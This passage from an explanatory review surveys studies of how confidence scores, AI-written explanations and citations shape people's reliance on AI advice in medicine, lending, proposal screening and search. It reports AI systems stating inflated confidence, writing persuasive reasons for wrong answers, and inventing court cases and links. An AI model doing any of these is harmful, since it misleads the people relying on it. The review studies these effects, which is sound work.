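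Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them spot errors. Discrimination, or how well people told correct answers from incorrect ones, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the answer and a few words about certainty, but the difference was not reliable. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that developers may have caused part of the problem by training models on human preferences, since people tend to prefer long, detailed answers.

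The researchers also had the models write that they were unsure, somewhat sure or sure, and people's ratings followed these phrases closely. When the researchers kept only the ratings of answers whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, both calibration and discrimination improved. They calculated this from existing data and did not test a chatbot that adjusted its own wording. In the multiple-choice tasks, people's own answers did not become more accurate, for much the same reason as in the census experiment. People chose the model's answer 82% of the time, and when they overruled it, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model was right in 39%.

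Those models are now old, but Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that commercially available models were still overconfident on average, particularly on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. The percentage a chatbot gives when asked how confident it is may therefore be misleading. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that designers not present a model's stated confidence as a calibrated probability unless they have validated it for the task.

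### When a score changes a decision

People may follow a score whether or not it is informative. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 people, most with little experience of lending, accepted or rejected eight loan applications. Most of the participants saw an AI's recommendation with a confidence score. When the score was high, they agreed with the recommendation more often and rated the decision as easier.

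| | Agreement when the AI was right | Agreement when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 88% (2 applications) | 79% (2 applications) |
| Low confidence | 57% (3 applications) | 72% (1 application) |

Cau and Spano picked applications on which high-confidence advice was right half the time and low-confidence advice was right three times out of four, so anyone who trusted the score was at a disadvantage. The score looked like a percentage, but it was a measure of the model's uncertainty converted to a scale from 0 to 100, not the chance that the advice was correct. The low scores ranged from 9% to 43%, and if a recommendation to accept a loan really had a 9% chance of being right, the AI should have recommended rejecting it.

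Their experiment cannot show how much of the extra agreement came from the score, because nobody saw the AI's advice without a score and applications with high scores may have looked like clearer cases. The census experiment is better evidence that scores affect reliance, because half of its participants made the same kind of decision without seeing a score.

Experts who have other evidence, however, may rely little on confidence scores. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams with help from 16 AI systems. On some questions, each team agreed on an answer and then saw answers from two AI systems, with confidence scores and explanations. A researcher watched recordings to see what the teams cited when they revised their answers. They cited agreement between the two AI systems in 54.8% of revisions, their own knowledge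 in 35.0%, and confidence scores in only 2.2%. When they cited confidence scores, their revised answers were right 52.3% of the time.

The teams had good reason to pay little attention to the scores, because the AI systems came from different developers and 90% from one did not mean the same as 90% from another. When a question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine, one system gave carbon with 93% confidence and another gave nitrogen, the correct answer, with 87%. In another part of the game, a system interrupted a question to answer "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately barred the system from interrupting again.

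Agreement between systems was a better guide. Every revision that the researcher attributed to agreement was correct. But Gor and colleagues report that teams abandoned a correct answer more than 10% of the time when both systems gave the same wrong answer, compared with 1.7% overall. The recordings may understate the effect of the scores, since a player could be swayed by a number without mentioning it.

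### Telling people about a system's limits

Designers can also try to improve people's judgement by describing the system's weaknesses in advance. In the skin-lesion experiment by Ventura and colleagues, each prediction came with two scores from 0 to 100, one for the likelihood of melanoma and one for reliability, based on how familiar the image was to the model. The two could conflict. For example, one melanoma score of 98 appeared beside a reliability score of 11. Before the task, people received one of five briefings. The most detailed one explained that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction.

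This disclosure changed how people rated individual predictions, compared with the briefing without examples. It did not change their scores on a general trust questionnaire after the researchers adjusted for how much each person tended to trust AI. It made no difference whether a briefing's examples showed confident or unconfident predictions. The researchers found no evidence that people's judgements became better calibrated over the 15 cases, but the statistical model that would have tested this directly did not give usable results.

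Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the briefing. The set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between people's trust ratings and the system's measured performance, and the briefing explained only about 3% more. But the system's measured performance differed between sets of cases, so the gap would have varied even if everyone had given the same rating. For the ratings themselves, the cases explained 6.4% of the variation and the briefing another 5.4%.

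Broader warnings seem to lower trust without making people more discerning. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tested descriptions of AI's risks on 500 people who were considering using chatbots for health information. The descriptions reduced trust but did not make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. Like the red banner, a general warning applies equally to every answer it covers.

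### Learning what a number means

People can learn to use even a badly calibrated score. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants worked with AI confidence scores that were too high, too low or reversed (higher for less accurate answers). Their accuracy and calibration improved with practice for all three kinds of score. To learn this, people have to find out which predictions were wrong and connect the errors with the scores. The people who rated skin lesions had little chance to do so, because only the researchers knew the correct diagnoses.

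The drone operator could learn that her software is right only 60% of the time when it reports 80% confidence, if someone investigated each burst and told her the result. She would have to relearn this if an update changed the scores. Without this feedback, she would probably believe an exaggerated score, or ignore it if she had a source she trusted more. Even after learning what the scores mean, she would label more bursts correctly only if she could label some of the low-scoring ones more accurately than the software, perhaps because she knew the drones' maintenance schedule.

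Displaying uncertainty can also discourage people from checking an AI's answers. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty on individual words made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at detecting its errors. Marking it at the level of relations did not increase agreement, but people clicked fewer links and did fewer web searches. They may have relied on the markings instead of looking at the evidence.

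## How explanations change reliance on right and wrong advice

An explanation can show the drone operator what a verdict is based on, which a confidence score of 80% does not. Knowing this would help her decide whether a software update on one of the drones is a good reason to reject the verdict.

The same text about packet rates could also lead her to accept the verdict because its clear writing looks like the work of a capable analyst, without checking it against anything she knows.

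### Evidence or a sign of competence

If people treat an explanation as evidence, they should use it to find some of the system's mistakes. They would then accept more right advice and reject more wrong advice, so both RAIR and RSR would rise. If they treat it as a sign that the system is competent, they should accept more advice of both kinds, so RAIR would rise and RSR would fall.

People do sometimes respond to an explanation's content. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had participants act as lenders using an AI that predicted the risk of default. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised female or non-white borrowers, participants were more likely to override its recommendation, even though following it would have earned the most profit. They were objecting to the unfairness the explanation revealed, not to an inaccurate prediction.

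Some people would rather not have that information. When bonuses depended on repayment, Chan's participants asked for the AI's predictions but avoided its explanations. Participants were less likely to avoid explanations presented as purely financial. In another experiment, participants undervalued explanations that would have complemented their own information and made their decisions more accurate.

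How much the quality of an explanation should count depends on whether wrong answers come with worse explanations. By Bayes' rule,

Odds that the answer is right after reading = odds before reading × (chance of such a good explanation if the answer is right ÷ chance if it is wrong)

If the software is right 73% of the time, the odds that a given answer is right are 2.7 to 1. If good explanations are twice as common with right answers as with wrong ones, reading a good one should raise the odds to 5.4 to 1, or a probability of 84%. If they are equally common with both, a good explanation should leave the operator's estimate at 73%.

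Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* that language models belong to the second case. People who are unsure tend to hesitate or hedge when they explain themselves, so listeners learn to associate a good explanation with a good answer. A language model can write equally fluent reasons for a right diagnosis and a wrong one, so a reader who carries over the habit from human conversation will trust the model too much. The explanation's content may still be useful to someone who can test it, such as an operator who knows about the update.

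### When an explanation makes checking worthwhile

Early studies often found that explanations improved decisions, but the AI in those studies was more accurate than the people it advised, so people could have improved just by agreeing with it more. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) used an AI about as accurate as its users on three sets of problems. The AI's advice made people more accurate, but adding explanations did not improve their accuracy further. Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct, as the competence account predicts.

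Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, proposed another reason for such results: the explanations saved people too little effort in checking the AI's answers. Reading an AI's explanation of its answer to a reading-comprehension question takes about as much work as reading the passage. Someone estimating the calories in a photographed meal gains little from a list of the AI's guesses for each ingredient. People in this position may sensibly accept the answer without checking it.

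A simple version of this account compares the expected benefit of a check with its cost. Let e be the chance that the system is wrong, d the chance that a check finds the error, L the loss avoided by finding it, and C the cost of the effort. Checking is worthwhile when

e × d × L > C

Suppose 20% of the software's verdicts are wrong and acting on a wrong one costs $150. If the software gives only a verdict, the operator has to search the traffic logs herself, which costs $30 of her time. These figures and the others in the table are invented.

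| What the operator sees | Chance of error, as she judges it | Chance of finding an error | Expected benefit | Cost of checking | Does she check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 20% | 90% | $27 | $30 | No |
| Short explanation she can test | 20% | 80% | $24 | $10 | Yes |
| Long technical explanation | 20% | 80% | $24 | $30 | No |
| Fluent explanation with nothing to test | 20% | 10% | $3 | $10 | No |
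| Short explanation that wins her over | 5% | 80% | $6 | $10 | No |

The last row shows how an explanation can be both evidence and a sign of competence. It makes checking cheap, but it also leads her to believe that the software is wrong only 5% of the time. The true benefit of a check is still $24, but she skips it because she believes it is worth $6. Checking would be worth less if it sometimes led her to reject a correct verdict, which the calculation assumes never happens.

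Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, people followed wrong advice equally often with and without explanations, as in earlier research. On harder mazes, which took more effort to solve alone, explanations reduced overreliance, and easier explanations reduced it further.

People also relied less on wrong advice when a correct answer earned them more money, which corresponds to a larger L. In the last experiment, Vasconcelos and colleagues measured how much money an explanation was worth to participants, who valued explanations more when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to understand.

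These results count against the idea that explanations always encourage blind acceptance. But mazes are unusually well suited to checking, because anyone who takes the time can see whether a route runs into a wall. A patient reading an explanation about a mole may be unable to check any of it. For that patient, a shorter explanation would lower C but leave d close to zero.

### Gains on right advice and losses on wrong advice

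Khanna and colleagues measured separately how explanations affected reliance on right and wrong advice. They gave 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital 15 cases each and asked them to choose the best of five drugs. The students divided 100 points among the drugs according to how likely they thought each was to be correct, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, and divided the points again. They earned more for accurate answers. Half saw only the recommendation, and the rest also saw the model's reasons.

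In one case, a 68-year-old man who had survived a heart attack needed a drug to control the fats in his blood. The AI gave atorvastatin a 70% chance of being correct and fenofibrate 30%. Its explanation favored atorvastatin because of the man's heart disease, but also included the facts that his triglycerides, a type of fat, were far too high and that fenofibrate works particularly well in severe cases. A student who knew when high triglycerides take priority could have used this information to test the recommendation, but a student who did not would have seen a well-informed argument for atorvastatin.

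When the AI was right, explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points compared with a bare recommendation. When it was wrong, explanations lowered their accuracy by 4.9 points. The AI was right in about 73% of cases, so the average effect was

0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 ≈ 3.3 points

The explanations therefore helped overall, although they did harm in more than a quarter of cases. A less accurate AI would produce a smaller benefit. If a is its accuracy, explanations neither help nor harm when

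6.3a = 4.9(1 − a), so a = 4.9 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 44%

This break-even point assumes that both effects stay fixed as the AI's accuracy changes, but they probably would not. Students who discovered that the AI was usually wrong would give its explanations less weight. A worse AI would also fail on easier cases, where its wrong advice could mislead more students who would otherwise have answered correctly. At 44% accuracy, advice with explanations would be only as good as the same advice without them. The students averaged 61.7% on a preliminary test without help, so they might have done better to ignore such an AI.

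Khanna and colleagues also inferred how accurate the students thought the AI was from how far they moved their points after seeing its advice. With explanations, the students acted as if the AI were 88.2% accurate when it was right and 79.2% accurate when it was wrong. Both figures are too high, but the difference suggests students could partly tell good advice from bad, probably from their own knowledge.

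Explanations seem to have made it harder for students to tell wrong advice from right. With explanations, the amount by which students revised their beliefs increased by 0.084 for wrong advice and by only 0.030 for right advice. This comparison may overstate the harm, because right advice often matches what a student already thinks and leaves less to revise. But if explanations had helped students detect errors, students should have revised less after wrong advice.

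When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered students' accuracy more if it also showed probabilities. Accuracy fell by 3.1 points among students who saw one recommended drug, and by 6.6 points among those who saw the AI's top two choices with a percentage for each, as in the atorvastatin case. Khanna and colleagues suggest that the percentages left students in doubt and the explanation then persuaded them to follow the AI.

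In a smaller trial, reported in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations made the students' diagnoses less accurate, but correct explanations did not significantly improve accuracy. Students were not reliably more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

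That trial cannot isolate the effect of explanations. According to *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, the comparison group answered its 25 questions from the US medical licensing exam with no AI help, so the harm came from wrong answers and their explanations together. With 111 students in three groups, the trial could also have missed a modest gain from correct advice.

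The balance of gains and losses also depends on what people already know. Right advice can help only on questions a person would otherwise get wrong, and wrong advice can do harm only on the rest. A bad explanation could therefore hurt students who already knew most of the answers much more than a good one could help them.

### Why expertise changes the result

The most direct comparison of people with and without medical training comes from dermatology. In Xu, Hu and colleagues' *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), 623 members of the public judged whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 photographs, and the AI was right about ten. The simplest display gave the AI's prediction with a confidence score. The others added a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction, similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation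 written by a language model.

The table shows how many percentage points people's accuracy changed after they received the AI's help.

| Display | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

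Compared with the prediction and score alone, written explanations raised participants' accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. If those effects stayed fixed, the AI would have to be right more than about 58% of the time for explanations to improve overall accuracy, a higher threshold than for Khanna's medical students. The 6.5-point drop was statistically significant, but overall accuracy did not differ reliably between the four displays.

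One model made the predictions and another wrote the explanations, so the explanations could not show how the predictions were made. They seldom described features absent from the photograph. More often, they cited warning signs that were unclear or only partly present. In one case, the AI mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, and the explanation cited its mismatched halves. A reader could confirm this by looking, and would then be more convinced of the wrong answer. To find the error, the reader would have to know that harmless moles can be lopsided too.

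People were also poor judges of the explanations. When the AI was right, written explanations helped more than heat maps or similar images, and the difference was clearest for explanations that dermatologists had rated low quality. This result fits the competence account better than the evidence account.

In a second experiment, Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming the skin condition in a photograph without a list of options. Without the AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. The AI's help raised this by more than 20 percentage points, and its wrong predictions had almost no effect on their accuracy. Written explanations also brought the physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy, even when the AI was wrong.

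In Xu's interpretation, experts and beginners use explanations differently. An expert can compare an explanation with what they already know. For a less experienced user, he says in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence that convinces them". In the cost-benefit account, the expert is more likely to find an error and needs less effort to look for it.

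The physicians' resistance to wrong advice is less impressive given their low accuracy. They were right 11.5% of the time, so they had few right answers that wrong advice could change. Xu and colleagues gave the same task to 320 medical students and found more "deferential" people among them, meaning people who were correct only when the AI was correct. But a person who didn't know the answers to the cases the AI got wrong would also fit that description, even without deferring to the AI.

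It is also uncertain whether physicians do better without explanations. Zewe (2026), in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians performed best with only a prediction. They improved 8.1 points less with written explanations than with the prediction and score alone, but a difference that large could easily be due to chance (p = .27).

Explanations sometimes did more harm to students who knew more. Khanna and colleagues looked separately at students who scored well but were suitably unsure of their answers. Explanations raised this group's accuracy by 3.6 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 12.4 points when the AI was wrong. At 73% AI accuracy, the group would lose about 0.7 points on average, and it would break even at about 78%. The students who gained most, by 9.9 points, knew little but were very confident.

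These good students had more right answers than their classmates, so they could be talked out of more of them, and their doubts may have made that easier. They were also still students, while Xu's physicians had practised for an average of six years, and that experience may help more in spotting a bad argument than a high test score does. The subgroups in Khanna's experiment were small parts of a sample of 257, so their exact figures are less reliable than the overall ones.

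Experienced specialists can benefit from explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% with the AI's predictions alone and 82.7% when they also had explanations. With the explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, found a larger benefit among 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases. Some received a brief answer with little or no explanation, others a step-by-step explanation, and others a list of five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each. Those who received step-by-step explanations were 7.2 points more accurate than those who received the brief answer.

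Part of that difference came from better advice. Asking the model to reason step by step raised the model's accuracy from 75% to 80%. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, the step-by-step group was still ahead. The advantage was no longer significant when they kept only cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format, but that restriction excluded many of the cases where the model's help mattered most.

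Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians catch the model's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list of five diagnoses. When the model's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the brief answer. With the list, they followed its top diagnosis 80.0% of the time. Radiologists may have assumed the list was complete and stopped looking for other diagnoses.

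Seeing the AI's answer first may weaken the protection that expertise gives against wrong advice. Xu and colleagues asked half of their participants to make a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The others saw the AI's prediction first and later reconsidered their answers with it hidden. Final accuracy was about the same in both groups. But among physicians given written explanations, the share who were correct only when the AI was correct was 19 points higher if they had seen the AI's answer first.

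A physician who has already made a diagnosis can use the explanation to test it, while one who reads the explanation first may look at the photograph with the AI's answer in mind. The evidence for this is thin. With about 19 physicians in each group, the 19-point difference amounts to three or four people. Among the public, the corresponding increase averaged 8.4 points and could have been due to chance.

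### Judgements with no answer to look up

Many decisions have no correct answer that a person could check at the time. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 people screened 48 proposals for improving access to health care. The proposals were entries in a competition run by MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose. The screeners decided whether each proposal was good enough to advance to the next round. They worked either without AI help, with GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the proposal, or with that recommendation and a written reason for it.

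Screeners with AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal. Adding reasons made no significant difference when the AI recommended failing a proposal on objective criteria, which a screener can check in the application, such as whether a document is missing. On subjective criteria, such as whether an idea is original, screeners have to use personal judgement and can't check the AI's claim in the same way. They followed its recommendations on these criteria 12 points more often when it gave reasons.

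The effect was about the same for the 72 experts as for the 156 other screeners. Lane and colleagues counted people as experts if they worked for, sponsored or reviewed for MIT Solve, so many of these experts may have had no special knowledge of health care. Even a specialist would find it hard to prove that a judgement about originality was wrong.

Mouse-tracking data showed that screeners who clicked more on the AI's objective reasons for failing a proposal were more likely to override it, especially when they were given written explanations. Lane and colleagues take this as a sign of closer scrutiny. The correlation does not show that clicking led to the overrides, because people who already doubted a recommendation may have clicked more to find support.

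Following the advice more often did not lead to better decisions. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a later analysis of 3,002 decisions, found that screeners given AI recommendations, with or without explanations, did better than those without AI help, but the explanations brought no further improvement. Explanations that were persuasive or consistent across several criteria made screeners more likely to agree with the AI. Explanations also seemed to lead screeners to reject more of the unconventional proposals with high potential.

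The newest version of the research, *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), is more critical of explanations. It reports that recommendations improved decisions when given alone but not when given with explanations. Screeners with explanations were especially likely to follow advice to reject a proposal, and they turned down more of the proposals that an independent expert panel would have passed. The versions differ on whether explained advice was better than no advice, but none found it better than the recommendation alone. These findings all assume the panel was right, since nobody yet knows which rejected projects would have succeeded.

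### Higher accuracy with fewer errors caught

An explanation can raise average accuracy while making people worse at noticing errors, because most systems are right more often than they are wrong. In 1,000 decisions like those in Khanna's experiment, the AI would be right 730 times and wrong 270 times. With explanations, the students would give about 46 more correct answers when the AI was right and about 13 fewer when it was wrong, a net gain of about 33.

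An explanation can produce such an improvement without containing anything useful. In the melanoma experiment, members of the public averaged 75.8% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right on 83.3% of the photographs, so anything that made people agree with it more often would have tended to raise their scores. If they had agreed every time, they would have scored 83.3% without catching any of its errors.

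Whether that is a good outcome depends on why a person is reviewing the advice. If all mistakes are equally bad and the only aim is to make fewer of them, the explanation is worth having. But a hospital that asks a doctor to review an AI's diagnoses does so partly to catch the AI's mistakes, and some mistakes are much worse than others. With Khanna's figures, the net benefit disappears if the mistakes that explanations cause are on average about 3.5 times as harmful as those they prevent.

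Experiments on catching AI errors have produced less certain results than some headlines suggest. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes a set of studies by Cohen, Kraus, Feng and Bloch in which people corrected 16.2% of an AI's mistakes when it gave an explanation and 37.5% when it gave only the probability that its answer was right. In August 2026 the researchers revised their paper, changed its title from "The Persuasion Paradox" to a more neutral one, and reported that the differences in error correction among the four kinds of help they tested fell just short of statistical significance (p = .055).

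*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared an AI's predictions alone with predictions accompanied by explanations of varying persuasiveness. The explanations made people rely on the AI somewhat more but did not substantially change their accuracy at any level of persuasiveness. There was some early evidence that the most persuasive explanations made decisions worse.

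## How citations affect trust and checking

An explanation comes from the same system as the verdict it supports, so a person who knows little about the subject has nothing to compare it with. A citation points to evidence outside the system. If the drone software links its verdict to the log entries for a burst of traffic, the operator can open them and see how many packets arrived and from which device.

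A citation may make a reader trust the verdict more even if she never opens the link, because a numbered source after a sentence suggests that someone has looked the matter up.

### Authority, links and support

An answer can appeal to authority and include a working link without supporting its claim. "Security researchers have linked this pattern to attacks" mentions evidence but gives the operator nothing to open. A link to an article about flood attacks gives her something to open, but the article can't show whether this burst was an attack. The log entries would support the verdict if they showed a flood coming from the suspect device.

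Biswas and Lin begin *Signals, Evidence, and Context* with *Mata v. Avianca*, a case in which a US federal court sanctioned lawyers who had cited court decisions invented by an AI system. They then examined 368,644 real chatbot exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable claim. Phrases invoking research, experts or other authorities appeared in 31.9% of the answers, and written-out web addresses appeared in 1.33%. The two were almost uncorrelated.

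Both figures need adjusting. The researchers found the phrases by matching word patterns, and in a small sample only 67% of the matches invoked an authority, which would put the share nearer 21%. The count of links is probably too low, because the saved records omit some of what users saw. Only 0.5% of the saved answers from Perplexity, an AI search engine, contain a web address, although its answers normally come with several sources. The true ratio is therefore smaller than 24 to 1, but these records don't show by how much.

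### How often sources support the claims

An auditor has to open a source and compare it with a claim to find out whether it supports the claim. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on how websites get AI systems to cite them, describes such an audit by Xu and colleagues (2026). They split AI-generated answers into 98,020 single factual claims and judged about 11% of them insufficiently supported. According to the survey, the auditors could not retrieve every page, and some of their judgements were uncertain.

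At a failure rate of 11% per claim, an answer with ten claims would have a 69% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim if failures were independent (1 − 0.89¹⁰). Failures probably cluster in the worst answers, which would make the true figure lower.

Results on citation quality vary with the task and the scoring standard. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports two tests of systems that search the web repeatedly and write long reports with citations. On 100 PhD-level research tasks, the cited page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. On 100 tasks drawn from real use of Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The two tests measure different things, so the lower score does not show that citations got worse.

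An unsupported claim may still be true. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces citation mistakes in AI research systems. It separates claims that the evidence does not fully support from claims that the system had good evidence for but cited incompletely or not at all. A reader who opens an incomplete citation may find nothing about the claim and reject a correct answer, which is underreliance.

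A source can also support a claim and be wrong. According to the survey, another audit found that 71% to 86% of the sources chatbots cited were credible, depending on the chatbot and the topic. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) found that AI search results linked to fewer highly credible sources and more low-credibility ones than traditional search results did.

Some of the pages that chatbots cite are AI-generated. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, then ran the cited pages through an AI-detection tool. The tool labelled about 16% of 19,154 pages as AI-generated. Detection tools make mistakes, and an AI-generated page can be accurate, but a reader who takes such a page as independent confirmation may be relying on another chatbot's unverified output.

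The oldest problem is links to pages that don't exist. In 2025, Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* reported that AI search tools invented links and cited copied versions of news articles. The usual benchmarks do not test whether a cited link exists. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found no benchmark that covers every step from the claim to the citation, the passage and the reliability of the source. A system can therefore score well on one step while failing on another.

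### From noticing a link to changing an answer

Even a perfect source helps only if the user notices the link, opens it, finds the relevant passage, understands what it implies and revises their judgement, and some users drop out at each step.

Some users never see the link to a source. Google places an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above many search results. On a computer, the summary highlights up to three sources, but on a phone it may show none until the user taps "Show more".

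People rarely click on the sources cited in AI search summaries. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a results page had an AI Overview, people clicked on a source cited in it in about 1% of visits and on an ordinary search result in 8%. When there was no overview, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits. They were also more likely to stop browsing altogether after visiting a page with an overview (26% of visits) than one without (16%).

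The 1% figure is slightly uncertain because the researchers counted clicks only on the first three sources and collected the search pages in April, when the overview may have differed from what the person saw in March. They also could not tell whether overviews caused people to click less. The differences remained after they adjusted for the length and form of the question, but overviews may appear mainly for questions that need only a short answer, such as a film's running time, which give people little reason to open a source.

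People seldom open sources even when their task is to judge accuracy. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to study answers from nine chatbots and assess their accuracy. The students hovered over references less than 25% of the time with every chatbot and clicked them at most about 12% of the time, though these rates are imprecise because the sample was so small. They still rated their satisfaction with most chatbots above 4 out of 5, including one whose references the researchers had rated poorly.

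Users can also question the chatbot itself. In 28.7% of the qualifying exchanges that Biswas and Lin studied, the user's next message asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer. The logs do not record clicks or other browsing, so a user who opened three sources and then moved on is counted as having accepted the answer. Asking "Are you sure?" is counted as scrutiny, even though the user is only asking the system that made the claim.

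Users questioned answers far more often in some conversations than in others. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five qualifying exchanges, users questioned at least 71% of the answers. Such conversations were more common when people wanted technical help (14%) than when they wanted help with writing (5%). Technical advice often fails as soon as someone tries it, which may prompt users to object without any source.

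Readers who open a cited page may not find the answer there. One question in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) was whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The links led to pages about Brazil and about the continent's population, so readers had to find both populations and divide one by the other.

Even people who check the sources can accept a wrong answer. Kim and colleagues first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. When ChatGPT was wrong and people checked its sources, they rejected its answer seven times and accepted it four times. One person who succeeded was calculating how many grains of rice would end up on the last square of a Go board if each square held twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT had the board's size wrong, and the person noticed only after looking at the sources.

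Multiplying the steps shows how quickly the benefit shrinks:

Share of errors caught = share of links opened × share of pages that reveal the error × share of readers who notice × share who change their answer

Suppose the drone operator opens 25% of the links, 80% of the pages would reveal an error, she notices it 70% of the time, and she then changes her answer 90% of the time. With these invented figures, she would catch about 13 of every 100 errors through the sources. If she opened only 1% of the links, as in the Google data, she would catch about one in 200, and better sources could not raise that above one in 100.

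### Trust in answers with relevant, random and wrong links

If people seldom open citations, much of a citation's influence must come from its appearance. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested this by attaching irrelevant links to answers.

Their 303 participants each typed ten of their own questions into a website, which returned answers from GPT-4 cut to three sentences. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned people to see zero, one or five citations. Some people with citations got relevant links, and others got links picked at random from earlier participants' questions. Each citation appeared as a number in square brackets, and people could see the web address only by hovering over the number.

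Even the relevant links were added after GPT-4 had written its answer, so they were not its sources. The website searched Google for each answer and attached the top results. Participants saw pages on the same subject, which might or might not support the answer's claims.

Both groups that saw citations trusted the answers more than the group that saw none, but five citations were no better than one. Average trust on a ten-point scale was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Trust was already fairly high without citations, and the gain was less than half a point.

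Ding and colleagues' statistical model only weakly supports their conclusion that even random citations raised trust. Relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points. The effect of random ones was 0.27 points smaller, which leaves a gain of about 0.13. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.09, so this gain could easily be due to chance. The model also treated all 3,040 ratings as independent, although most people gave ten, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

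The screen design is better evidence for the conclusion. A random citation looked exactly like a relevant one until someone moved the mouse over it, and people did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). For the other answers, random and relevant citations should therefore have had the same effect.

That makes the 0.27-point trust gap between answers with random links and answers with relevant ones puzzling. For a tenth of the answers to produce it, discovering a random link would have had to lower trust by nearly three points. But answers whose random links people had inspected averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 points below the average for all answers with citations. People who discovered a random link also did not rate the next few answers lower. Some of the gap may therefore come from chance differences between the groups or the questions they asked.

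In a larger experiment, *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) found that people trusted AI search results less than traditional ones on average. Adding reference links increased trust in the AI results, even when the links were wrong or invented, as *The Rise of AI Search* also reports. Trust fell when highlighting showed how confident the AI was in its statements, whether that confidence was high or low.

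People should have trusted highlighted statements more when confidence was high and less when it was low. Instead, they seem to have taken any highlighting as a warning and any link as reassurance. However, the experiment measured trust in the results, so its findings may not apply to reliance.

### Sources that helped people reject wrong answers

Kim and colleagues measured people's actions as well as their attitudes. In their second study, 308 American adults each answered eight two-choice questions with help from "Theta", a fictional AI system whose answers the researchers had prepared. Theta was right on four questions and wrong on four. Each of its answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. Every participant saw each of these four combinations twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one.

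The questions came from children's books of surprising facts. The researchers kept only questions that fewer than half of a pilot group answered correctly, so the wrong answer looked more plausible than the right one. They generated the explanations with ChatGPT and took the sources from Perplexity. All the sources were real and relevant, and tended to be accurate.

| What came with Theta's answer | People right when Theta was right | People right when Theta was wrong | Agreement with right answers minus agreement with wrong ones |
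|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 21.8% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 17.2% | −4.6 points |
| Sources only | 73.4% | 31.8% | +5.2 points |
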